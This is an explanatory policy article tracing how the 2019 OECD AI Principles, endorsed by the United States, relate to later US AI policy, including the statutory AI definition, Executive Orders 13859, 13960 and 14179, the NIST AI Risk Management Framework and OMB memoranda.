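# The United States and the OECD AI Principles: the 2019 endorsement and later US policy

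## What the United States endorsed in 2019, and why

The OECD AI Principles are non-binding standards for artificial intelligence that 42 governments, including the US government, adopted in Paris on 22 May 2019. They were the first AI standard agreed among governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies, prepared the text and revised it in 2024. The text contains five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations for governments.

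The first administration of President Donald Trump endorsed the Principles while it was withdrawing from other international agreements, such as the Paris climate accord. The Principles may have shaped later US laws, orders and guidance on AI. It is also possible that the United States already favored this approach and would have written much the same rules without the OECD.

### What a Recommendation commits a government to

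The Principles are part of a longer legal instrument, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Decision of the OECD's governing Council, which binds every member that does not abstain. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "a political commitment" and expects its Adherents (the governments, members or not, that have signed up) to do their best to carry it out. The 2019 text sets no penalty for governments that do nothing, but it requires an OECD committee to report to the Council within five years on how Adherents are implementing it.

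Texts of this kind can still influence law. In its press release on the day of adoption, the OECD (2019) said that its 1980 Privacy Guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), the European Union was still considering those guidelines when it prepared its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in 2018. If the AI Principles follow the same pattern, their influence could take decades to show.

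The AI text took about a year to prepare. In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group included representatives of 20 governments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), and two of the center's own staff also took part. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee then drafted the text from the group's work, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the final version at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. On 22 May all 36 countries that were then OECD members adopted it, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

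American officials took part in the drafting. The privacy blogger Dissent (2019), in *A.I. and Privacy Concerns Get White House to Embrace Global Cooperation*, excerpted a New York Times report by Steve Lohr. Lohr wrote that the administration gave up its hands-off approach in September 2018 and began working closely with the OECD. The expert group first met that same month.

### The five principles and five recommendations

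The five principles speak mainly to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate one. In the 2019 wording they are:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards benefits for people and the planet, including less inequality.
2. **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as room for human decision.
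3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and be able to understand its results and challenge those that harm them.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly throughout their lives, and AI actors should keep their decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for how their systems function and for respecting the other four principles.

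The recommendations to governments are:

1. **Research and development.** Invest public money for the long term, encourage private investment, and support open datasets.
2. **A digital ecosystem.** Foster the infrastructure that AI needs and ways of sharing data and knowledge.
3. **An enabling policy environment.** Help systems move from research into use, allow controlled testing, and adapt regulation to encourage innovation and competition.
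4. **Skills and jobs.** Train people to work with AI and support workers whom it displaces.
5. **International co-operation.** Work with other governments on shared technical standards and comparable measurements.

Much of the text is loosely worded. Governments "should consider" investing, and AI actors should give information "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". A government could follow such wording in many ways, which made signing easy and makes compliance hard to test. A few passages are more specific. Under the third principle, people harmed by a system should be able to contest the result using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The second principle lists social justice and "internationally recognised labour rights" among the values that AI actors should respect. Neither phrase appears in the executive order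 on AI that Trump had signed three months earlier.

### The order that came first

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, a written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke, on 11 February 2019. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), launched a national strategy called the American AI Initiative. The order has five principles of its own: drive technological breakthroughs; develop technical standards and lower the barriers to testing and deploying AI; train workers; foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy; and promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI companies while keeping the technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

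Six objectives for agencies follow, covering research investment, access to federal data and computing power, fewer barriers to using AI, technical standards, training, and a plan to protect the American lead. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues guidance to federal agencies, had 180 days to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI, and had to publish a draft for comment first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, also had 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

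The order does not mention the OECD. It closely matches the Recommendation's advice to governments, since both cover research funding, data, training and easier deployment. It matches the five principles for AI actors much less closely. The order covers privacy and robustness, but it has no provision on explaining an AI system's results, on holding its operators accountable, or on inequality. Both texts address international matters, but Trump wanted access to foreign markets and protection against rivals, while the OECD's members wrote of sharing knowledge.

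The order came more than three months before the endorsement and a month before the OECD committee approved its final draft, so the adopted Principles cannot have caused it. The two texts may still be connected, because the administration had been working with the OECD since the previous September. Ideas could have passed in either direction, or the same American officials could have contributed them to both texts.

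### Kratsios in Paris

The fullest American explanation of the endorsement is a speech by Michael Kratsios, then Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy and a senior figure in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The full text is reposted as *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859* on LittleSis, a website that tracks connections among powerful people. Press reports from the time confirm several of the main passages. For example, Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* quotes the lines on common principles and light-touch policy.

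Kratsios almost certainly gave the speech on 21 May 2019, the day before the OECD adopted the principles. The White House's archived list, *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews*, dates the remarks 22 May, but he told the audience, "Tomorrow, we will unveil the OECD Recommendations on AI". A photograph in National Observer also shows him at OECD headquarters on 21 May, and OSTP tweeted a version of one of his lines that day.

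MIT Technology Review called Kratsios America's "recently appointed CTO", but he was still the nominee when he was in Paris. Trump had chosen him for the post of US Chief Technology Officer in March, as Axios' *After 2 years, Trump announces pick for U.S. chief technology officer* (2019) reported, but the Senate did not confirm him until 1 August, according to his official biography, the White House's *Michael Kratsios*. He led the US delegation to the ministerial meeting, so he was speaking for the government even though he had not yet been confirmed.

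Kratsios presented the adoption as the first time that America and "like-minded democracies" would commit to "common AI principles reflecting our shared values and priorities". He told the audience that the United States had worked with its partners in the OECD and the G7 to draft the principles. He said the Recommendation "calls for flexible, light touch policy environments" that support research and encourage innovation and competition. The third recommendation to governments does mention encouraging innovation and competition, but "light touch" is his own phrase. The adopted text asks governments to "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks, which they could do by adding rules or by removing them.

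His list of democratic principles also includes items that are not in the Recommendation, such as "free, fair, and reciprocal markets", a staple of Trump's trade policy. He does not mention transparency, accountability or human rights by name in the speech, though all three are prominent in the Recommendation.

In the middle of the speech, Kratsios argued against early regulation. He said policy should be in proportion to the effects of AI and rest on evidence, which comes only from letting people innovate. On this view, a government that regulates first loses both the benefits of innovation and the knowledge it would need to regulate well. He warned against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition". He also said "a rush to impose onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand America's competitive edge to authoritarian governments that do not share its values.

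This is a coherent position, but the Principles also allow others. Under the fourth principle, AI actors should guard against "foreseeable use or misuse" and manage risk at every phase of a system's life, which means acting on some harms before they happen. Kratsios could have answered that this duty falls on companies and does not give governments licence to regulate. The text supports either reading, and much of later American policy depends on which one an administration prefers.

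Kratsios named no authoritarian government, but MIT Technology Review drew the contrast with China, which is not an OECD member, citing its use of face recognition to watch ethnic groups. Formal support for such principles soon extended beyond democracies. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

Towards the end, Kratsios summarised the American AI Initiative and remarked that "those policies should sound familiar." He said he was pleased that the OECD's text addressed "so many of the issues" that the Initiative was already tackling. He was right about the overlap with the OECD's recommendations to governments, but he presented the text as confirmation of existing US policy. He announced no domestic changes to comply with it, and he noted that OECD members' laws and regulatory approaches differ, which left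 each member free to take its own approach.

### What Washington wanted from the OECD

The Commerce Department took the same position. On the day of adoption, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, published a statement by Fiona Alexander, the head of NTIA's international office. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019) wrote that the agreement "aligns with" the February order. She described the order as a call to work with international partners on innovation consistent with American values, leaving out the parts about opening markets and shutting out adversaries. She argued that the OECD was a good place for this work because its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, so the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation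 agenda" there.

OECD officials gave National Observer a less idealistic explanation. One said the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that the Europeans had been becoming the world's rule-setters since the GDPR. Anne Carblanc, head of the OECD's digital economy division, said the United States had made compromises with other countries throughout the negotiation. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, thought the country had been eager to set a path in line with the OECD's values.

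These are the impressions of people who negotiated with the Americans and had their own reasons to present the result as a success, but they fit what the Americans said in public. A government that dislikes regulation and expects someone to write global norms has good reason to help write them, among allies and in a non-binding form. Carblanc's remark about compromises would also explain how social justice and labour rights got into a text that this administration signed.

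### Reactions in 2019

Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the principles in an article for The Hill, *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. She thought it a mistake to dismiss them as another non-binding list, because they had united countries across regions when governments were wary of international agreements. She suggested that the European Commission's expert guidelines might struggle to spread beyond Europe, whereas any country that shared democratic values could sign up to the OECD's. She also saw a change in the US administration, which had said little about the ethics of AI before February.

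In *The U.S. Announces Endorsement of OECD’s Principles for Responsible AI* (2019), the law firm Crowell & Moring went further and told clients that the endorsement, together with the February order and a Pentagon strategy, showed an "unequivocal commitment to values-based AI". The OECD principles have no legal force, so endorsing them is limited evidence of such a commitment.

In *Data Sheet—Trump’s Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of Fortune's newsletter, Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) dismissed the Principles as uncontroversial and "mostly fluffy stuff", and thought about the same of Trump's executive order. They still called joining "undeniably better" than staying out, and contrasted it with the White House's refusal that month to support the Christchurch Call, an international pledge against extremism online.

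The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, recalled in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) that its president, Marc Rotenberg, had commended the administration for backing the OECD process and had also called for "red lines for certain AI applications". The Principles set out how AI actors should behave but do not prohibit any use of AI outright.

Cussins Newman also predicted that American policymakers would probably use the Recommendation "quite quickly", and pointed to the technical standards plan that NIST was then preparing. The prediction was reasonable, but the plan was an awkward test of it because Trump had already ordered the plan in February. Any resemblance to the Principles could have come from either his order or the Recommendation.

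### Citation, borrowing and resemblance

The same difficulty applies to the larger question of whether the endorsement changed US policy. Many US documents since 2019 call for safe, fair and accountable AI, but so do many documents written by people who never read the OECD Principles. It therefore helps to sort the evidence into three grades.

Citation is the strongest grade of evidence, and means that a US law, order or memorandum names the OECD or its Principles. This proves that the drafters knew the text, though they may have cited it without relying on it. Borrowing means that a US document reuses the OECD's wording, with or without naming the source. A distinctive phrase such as "capacity for human determination" would be good evidence of borrowing, since two drafters are unlikely to arrive at it separately, while a common word like "transparency" would be almost no evidence. Resemblance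 is the weakest grade, and means only that a US document expresses similar ideas.

Trump signed Executive Order 13859 before the Recommendation was final, yet the two have enough in common that Kratsios built part of a speech on the similarities. A policy's resemblance to the Recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the Recommendation influenced it.

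## The case that the Principles shaped US policy

In its overview of the Principles, the OECD correctly lists the United States among the jurisdictions that use its definition of an AI system in their laws and guidance. Within two years of the endorsement, Congress had written most of an OECD definition into federal law, and presidents of both parties have since relied on that definition. Several other US documents name the Principles. Together, this is respectable evidence that the endorsement influenced US policy, though the evidence is much stronger for the OECD's vocabulary than for the duties in the Principles.

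### The administration that signed

The earliest citations come from the first Trump administration. One is on an archived White House page about AI and American values, which dates from September 2020 or later. The page lists the endorsement among the administration's international achievements, links to the Principles and quotes the Kratsios speech. The administration also set a goal there of AI that is "understandable, trustworthy, robust, and safe", which is close to the OECD's third and fourth principles.

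Trump's February 2019 order left out explainability, but here it was an emphasis of federal research. The main example was a programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to develop techniques that help people understand why a system produced its output. DARPA had started the programme in 2017, before the OECD formed its expert group, so the research did not result from the Principles.

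The White House agreed with Kratsios about the direction of influence. It wrote that the Principles "reflect many of the priorities championed by the American AI Initiative", and named four: fewer barriers to innovation, long-term research, a trained workforce and public trust. The page shows that officials still thought the Principles worth claiming more than a year after the Paris endorsement, but it gives no example of a policy they changed because of the Principles.

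The administration endorsed much the same text again within six weeks, at the G20's June 2019 summit in Osaka. The White House later wrote that the G20 had "adopted" the Principles, while the OECD uses the milder "welcomed". The G20 principles are also non-binding, so the second endorsement brought in more governments but created no obligations.

The Global Partnership on AI is a better test, because the administration at first refused to join. Canada and France had proposed the partnership as a body of governments and experts to turn shared principles into practical projects. The United States was the only G7 country to stay out, arguing that too much attention to regulation would hamper innovation. It joined in May 2020, at a meeting of G7 science ministers that it chaired. The founding members committed to AI in line with the values in the OECD Recommendation, and the OECD hosted the secretariat.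 Since July 2024 the partnership has been part of the OECD's own work on AI.

The administration would hardly have joined a body founded on the Principles if it had been embarrassed by them. But Kratsios justified the change of mind mainly by the need for democracies to counter China's uses of the technology. The Principles gave the administration a comfortable basis for working with allies, and it could join without changing any domestic rules.

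### An OECD definition in federal law

Congress provided much better evidence. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up offices and committees to coordinate federal AI research, defines "artificial intelligence" in a provision codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Congress put the Act inside the annual defence bill and enacted it on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto, which concerned other parts of the bill.

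Two OECD texts could have been the source of the Act's definition: the short definition in the Recommendation and a longer description by the expert group that prepared the Principles. The OECD published the longer description in *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), and the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* dates it to 2018. One sentence of the Act's definition matches the Recommendation, and nearly all of the rest is in the expert group's description.

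| Element | OECD Recommendation | OECD expert group | U.S. Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | "AI system" | "AI system" | "artificial intelligence" |
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | same | same |
| Purpose | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | same | same |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | same, without the second comma | same, without the second comma |
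| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | same | same |
| Inputs | absent | "machine and/or human-based inputs" | "machine and human-based inputs" |
| Perception | absent | "perceive real and/or virtual environments" | "perceive real and virtual environments" |
| Modelling | absent | "in an automated manner e.g. with ML or manually" | "through analysis in an automated manner" |
| Use of the model | absent | "use model inference to formulate options for information or action" | same |
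| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | same | absent |

The statute and the expert group's description share 21 consecutive words, from "machine-based" to "environments". Both also omit the comma that the Recommendation has before "or decisions". The statute's wording therefore most likely came from the expert group's description, not from the Recommendation that the United States endorsed.

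That would fit a wider pattern, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most regulatory definitions of AI to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and to a 2019 paper in which the OECD published the expert group's work.

The extra clauses describe how a system turns inputs into outputs. In one OECD example, a credit-scoring system takes machine-based inputs (data about borrowers) and human-based inputs (rules) and produces a recommendation (a credit score). Its human-defined objective is to decide who gets a loan.

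Congress made only small changes, but they could matter in a dispute. It replaced "and/or" with "and", so on a literal reading a system must use both machine and human inputs to count as AI. It removed "or manually", which arguably leaves out systems whose models people write by hand. It also cut the sentence on autonomy.

The definition was already in its final form when three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) that March. The bill's nine opening findings do not mention the OECD or explain the changes to its wording. Of the three grades of evidence, this is borrowing without citation, and the matching text is far too long to be a coincidence.

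Congress could also have reused the five-part definition of AI in its 2018 defence authorisation act, which included systems "designed to think or act like a human". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, reproduces that definition and traces how legal definitions of AI descend from one another. It sorts nearly all existing and proposed definitions into four families. The 2018 definition heads one family and the OECD's heads another, to which the 2020 Act belongs. Congress therefore chose the OECD's wording over its own recent wording, which is real evidence of influence.

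In the handbook's entries on the OECD family, Custis, Walker and colleagues credit the Act with setting out the three functions of perceiving, abstracting and inferring. The OECD's expert group had already named all three, so Congress borrowed more than the handbook suggests. They also explain that Congress wanted a definition because Trump's order of February 2019 had called for a national strategy without properly defining AI. On this account, Congress was meeting an American need, though it took most of the wording from the OECD. Some of that wording may itself be American, since American experts took part in the OECD group.

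### Later uses of the definition

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which repeated the statutory definition of AI in full. Nine days later the OECD revised its own definition to keep up with developments such as generative AI. The new version drops "human-defined", allows for "explicit or implicit objectives", and adds "content" to the list of outputs. Congress has not adopted these changes, so US law still has the 2019 wording.

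Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept its definition of AI. His Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives AI "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". The order does not mention the OECD, and Trump or his staff may have used the definition only because it was already in US law. Custis and colleagues count six executive orders by Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025 that use the definition.

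Three more recent orders do not define AI, cite the statute or name the OECD. In November 2025 Trump launched a programme of AI-assisted science with *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In December he signed Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) to challenge state laws on AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed in June 2026. Its main term is "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations.

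The definition remains law despite these omissions, but it never became the only federal definition. Custis and colleagues point out that OMB's 2025 memorandum on how agencies use AI relies on the 2018 defence-law definition, and they consider this a mistake.

### The NIST framework

According to NIST, the 2020 Act also directed it to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST published the resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and its four functions are to assign responsibility for risks ("govern"), identify them ("map"), test for them ("measure") and act on the findings ("manage").

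NIST explicitly credits the 2019 OECD Recommendation, along with an international technical standard, as the source of its definition of an AI system. It kept the sentence on autonomy that Congress had cut from the statutory definition, so it must have gone back to the OECD's text and not just copied the statute. NIST also adapted its diagram of an AI system's life cycle from a 2022 OECD framework, and it addresses its advice to "AI actors", the Recommendation's term.

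The OECD may also have borrowed from NIST. NIST dropped "human-defined" from the definition and wrote that systems "generate outputs" ten months before the OECD made the same two changes. However, both could have taken the "generate outputs" wording from the technical standard.

NIST also compared the two texts in its draft *Crosswalk*, a table that matches the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI with terms from the OECD Recommendation, the EU's proposed AI Act, Executive Order 13960 of 2020 and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Some terms match closely, such as "safe" and the OECD's "safety". Others are further apart. For "valid and reliable", NIST lists the OECD's "robustness" and a phrase from the OECD's definition of the life cycle, whereas the 2020 order uses the words "accurate" and "reliable". The table is good evidence that the texts are compatible, but NIST could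 have drawn up a similar one for documents with no shared origin.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has the most practical content of the US texts that draw on the OECD. It is still in place, although the administration told NIST in 2025 to revise it.

### The Blueprint and the US–EU roadmap

Two documents from 2022 cite the Recommendation by name. In October OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems. OSTP noted that the United States had adopted the OECD Recommendation and described the Blueprint as consistent with it. The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The last two resemble the Recommendation's provisions on explaining results and on human determination. However, OSTP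 wrote about "automated systems" rather than using the OECD's definition of an AI system.

Biden built on both the Blueprint and the NIST framework in Executive Order 14110, so the Blueprint lost its main support in federal policy when Trump revoked that order. The Blueprint had never been binding, so there was nothing to repeal. It remains available on the archived Biden White House website.

In December 2022 the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for US and EU ministers, issued a joint roadmap on tools for trustworthy AI and risk management. The two sides presented it as a way to uphold their shared commitment to the OECD Recommendation. They planned to develop common terminology, cooperate on technical standards and track risks jointly, and they published a first list of shared terms in May 2023. This is the clearest case of the US government treating the Recommendation as a commitment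 to act on. However, the roadmap has no legal force, and it depended on a council whose last ministerial meeting under Biden took place in April 2024.

### Does the definition carry the duties?

In the first paragraph of the Recommendation's operative text, governments agree on what terms mean "for the purpose of this Recommendation". The principles and the advice to governments come in later paragraphs. A legislature can therefore adopt the definition without the rest, as Congress did when it placed the OECD's wording at the start of a chapter on research.

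Drafters often reuse existing definitions. In the web version of the Aspen handbook, Garcia, Tursman and colleagues report that laws with very different goals repeat the same definitions, while the assumptions behind the wording get lost. They add that companion terms such as "deployer" or "high-risk system" often determine who is covered. The 2020 Act has no such terms because it does not regulate anyone's use of AI.

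Biden's and Trump's orders share a definition of AI and little else. Biden's order called for safety testing, protection against discrimination and support for workers. Trump's order told officials to find and undo any actions taken under Biden's that stood in the way of "global AI dominance". An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Executive Order 14179* (2026), describes Trump's order as a turn "away from the risk-management and safeguard-oriented approach" of the Biden years. Risk management is part of the fourth principle, and using the borrowed definition did not prevent the turn away from it.

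Adams and colleagues also trace the definition of an AI system in Colorado's 2024 AI Act to the OECD's revised text. Legislators used that definition in rules against algorithmic discrimination. In his December 2025 order, Trump singled out the Colorado law for criticism and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such state laws, although both sides of the dispute have used OECD definitions.

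Supporters of the Principles can fairly argue that a government can carry out a non-binding text through voluntary guidance, and that the NIST framework is a detailed method for the risk management the fourth principle recommends. The Act also funds research and training, as the OECD advises, though Trump had ordered agencies to prioritize both before the Recommendation was adopted.

The reply works for risk management but not for the more specific duties that the OECD placed on AI actors. Congress has passed no general law that lets people harmed by an AI system obtain a plain explanation and challenge the result. The closest US counterpart was in the Blueprint, which no agency or company ever had to follow.

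## The case that US policy ran on its own course

The opposing view is that the United States would have written much the same AI policy even if the OECD had never produced its Principles. The best evidence is two US texts that do not cite the Principles, although there was good reason to. The first Trump administration issued both in late 2020, about eighteen months after the Paris endorsement. Its officials knew the Principles well, since the White House website listed the endorsement as an achievement around the same time.

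### The order that never names the OECD

Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), on 3 December 2020. It sets rules for how federal agencies use AI in their own work. The order does not mention the OECD, though commentators often link it to the OECD Principles.

Trump cited American sources instead. The order refers twice to his own February 2019 order, and it cites the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI (February 2020) and two similar documents from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (July 2020). None of these defence and intelligence documents is a law, so Trump was willing to cite non-binding principles when they were American. In its summary of the order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House wrote that the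 new principles "build upon" those of the defence and intelligence communities. It also mentioned a continued commitment to AI "underpinned by democratic values", which resembles the OECD's language, but the summary doesn't mention the OECD either.

For a definition of AI, the order points to section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Congress enacted that law in August 2018, a month before the OECD's expert group first met, so the definition owes nothing to the Principles. It counts any of five things as AI:

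1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience;
2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system that thinks or acts like a human by design, including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
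5. a system that acts rationally by design, such as a software agent or robot that plans and acts to achieve goals.

The OECD's definition describes what a system does, while the 2018 definition mostly compares machines with people. The two cover much of the same software, but they are too different for either to be an edited version of the other.

The order requires agencies to follow nine principles when they design, develop, buy or use AI. It gave OMB 180 days to publish a roadmap of its planned guidance. Every year, each agency must list its current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones, and publish the list as far as practicable. Each agency must also check its existing systems against the order every year, and has 120 days to plan how to fix or retire any that fall short.

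The order does not apply to the Defense Department, to agencies wholly within the intelligence community, or to AI in national security systems at any agency. It also excludes AI research and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The Recommendation has no such exclusions. The order's wording is firmer, though, because agencies "shall" follow its principles, while under the Recommendation AI actors "should" follow the OECD's. But the order gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

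### Nine principles beside five

The comparison below uses the OECD's 2019 wording, the version in force when Trump signed the order.

| Executive Order 13960 | Closest OECD principle | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful and respectful of "our Nation's values" | Human-centred values and fairness | Partial: the order refers to the Constitution, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not to human rights, democratic values or fairness |
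| Purposeful and performance-driven | Robustness, security and safety | Partial: both involve managing risk, but only the order seeks benefits that "significantly outweigh the risks" |
| Accurate, reliable and effective | Robustness, security and safety | Partial: the OECD wants systems to "function appropriately" |
| Safe, secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | Close |
| Understandable | Transparency and explainability | Partial: the order gives people no way to challenge a result |
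| Responsible and traceable | Accountability; robustness, security and safety | Close |
| Regularly monitored | Robustness, security and safety | Partial: only the order has a rule on switching systems off |
| Transparent | Transparency and explainability | Close, though the order concerns disclosure of agencies' uses of AI to Congress and the public |
| Accountable | Accountability | Close |
| No counterpart | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None |

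The order and the Recommendation match closely on safety, transparency and accountability, but these appear in almost every list of AI principles, so the matches show only a resemblance. The order uses none of the Recommendation's more distinctive terms, such as "AI actors" or "human determination". Both texts use the word "trustworthy", but Trump had already used it in February 2019.

The gaps are more informative. The nine principles don't cover reducing inequality or protecting the environment, both of which the OECD puts under inclusive growth. Nor do they mention fairness or discrimination by name. Civil rights law already prohibits much discrimination, and the order requires agencies to obey that law but adds nothing to it on this point.

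Trump's most revealing substitution was "our Nation's values", which appealed to American values and law where the OECD's members had appealed to human rights and democratic values that all of them could claim to share. In its draft table comparing AI texts, NIST paired Trump's principle with the OECD's "human-centered values and fairness", which was probably the best match available, though a loose one.

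### The rule on switching off faulty systems

The order was ahead of the OECD in one respect. Under it, agencies should maintain ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications that perform inconsistently with their intended use or with the order. The 2019 Recommendation has no equivalent. It calls for safeguards such as a capacity for human determination, and its definition of a system's life cycle notes that the decision to retire a system may come at any point during operation, but neither provision requires that someone be able to turn off a system that does not work as intended.

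The OECD added such a rule in its May 2024 revision, almost three and a half years after Trump's order. The current wording, on the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* page, calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk "undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

The OECD therefore cannot have been the source of the American rule, which counts against the simple account that the OECD wrote principles and the United States then adopted them. The American rule may have influenced the OECD text, but this is unproven, because the two texts share no distinctive wording and an off switch is an obvious idea.

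### OMB's advice to regulators

Sixteen days before Trump signed the order, OMB sent agencies memorandum M-21-06, on how to regulate AI in the private sector. OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) was the memorandum that Trump had ordered in February 2019, and it was more than a year late. It has ten principles:

- public trust in AI
- public participation
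- scientific integrity and information quality
- risk assessment and management
- benefits and costs
- flexibility
- fairness and non-discrimination
- disclosure and transparency
- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

OMB did not name the OECD here either. It attributed the principles to Trump's February 2019 order and to "longstanding Federal regulatory principles and practices", and the 25 footnotes refer only to American documents. Several of the ten principles come from ordinary US administrative law. For example, the instruction to weigh benefits and costs cites a 1993 executive order by President Bill Clinton.

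The memorandum comes closest to mentioning the OECD Principles in a passage on international cooperation, where OMB wrote that agencies "should consider existing international frameworks to which the United States has committed itself". The Principles were an obvious candidate, and an official who already knew of the endorsement might have thought of them, but the memorandum gave no information about them.

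The OMB memorandum also differs from the OECD principles in emphasis. OMB told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", and to consider new regulation only after deciding it was necessary. Kratsios had made much the same argument in Paris. The memorandum fits the OECD's recommendation that governments adapt their rules to encourage innovation, but it turns the OECD's five principles for AI actors into factors for regulators to consider before acting.

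Brookings, a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism without discussing the OECD. In *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, it approved of the sector-by-sector, risk-based approach and found the ten principles consistent with the advice of leading experts on AI ethics. But it objected that OMB had turned the principles into a checklist agencies had to complete before making any new rule, which suggested "an intent to preempt regulatory actions". Brookings thought some areas, including medical devices and hiring, already needed tougher rules or enforcement.

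The case for a separate American course is weakest on M-21-06, which is closer to the Recommendation than Executive Order 13960 is. The memorandum names fairness and lists human rights and the rule of law among American values. OMB titled its list "Principles for the Stewardship of AI Applications", and the OECD titled its own "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". On disclosure, OMB wrote that information should be easy for the public to understand, might include telling people when AI is in use, and should depend on context and "the technical state of the art". The OECD's transparency principle has all four elements. The shared phrases are too short to prove borrowing, but "stewardship" is an unusual word for two sets of drafters to choose independently.

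### What Congress and OMB did with the order

Executive Order 13960 lasted longer than most AI policy of its time. Biden left it in place, and Congress wrote parts of it into law. In the Advancing American AI Act (2022), Congress told OMB what to consider when writing guidance on agencies' use of AI. The list includes the principles in Trump's order, a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and advice from other agencies and outside experts, but not the OECD Principles. Congress also required agencies other than the Defense Department to maintain, for five years, inventories of their AI uses.

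The Act uses the 2018 definition of AI, as does the AI in Government Act of 2020, which first required OMB to write the guidance. Congress enacted the AI in Government Act on 27 December 2020, five days before the research law whose definition came from the OECD. Congress thus used the OECD's wording for research programmes but kept its own definition for the government's use of AI, where most of the binding federal rules are.

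Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes the memoranda as a link between the principles in executive orders and agencies' daily work. In April 2025, after Trump returned to office, OMB replaced its Biden-era memorandum on agencies' use of AI with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). M-25-21 repeatedly relies on Executive Order 13960, including for the instruction that agencies' use of AI must be "trustworthy, secure, and accountable". It keeps the 2018 definition of AI, and its main text does not mention the OECD.

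Most of M-25-21 is about adopting AI faster, but it also sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must safely stop using any system that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

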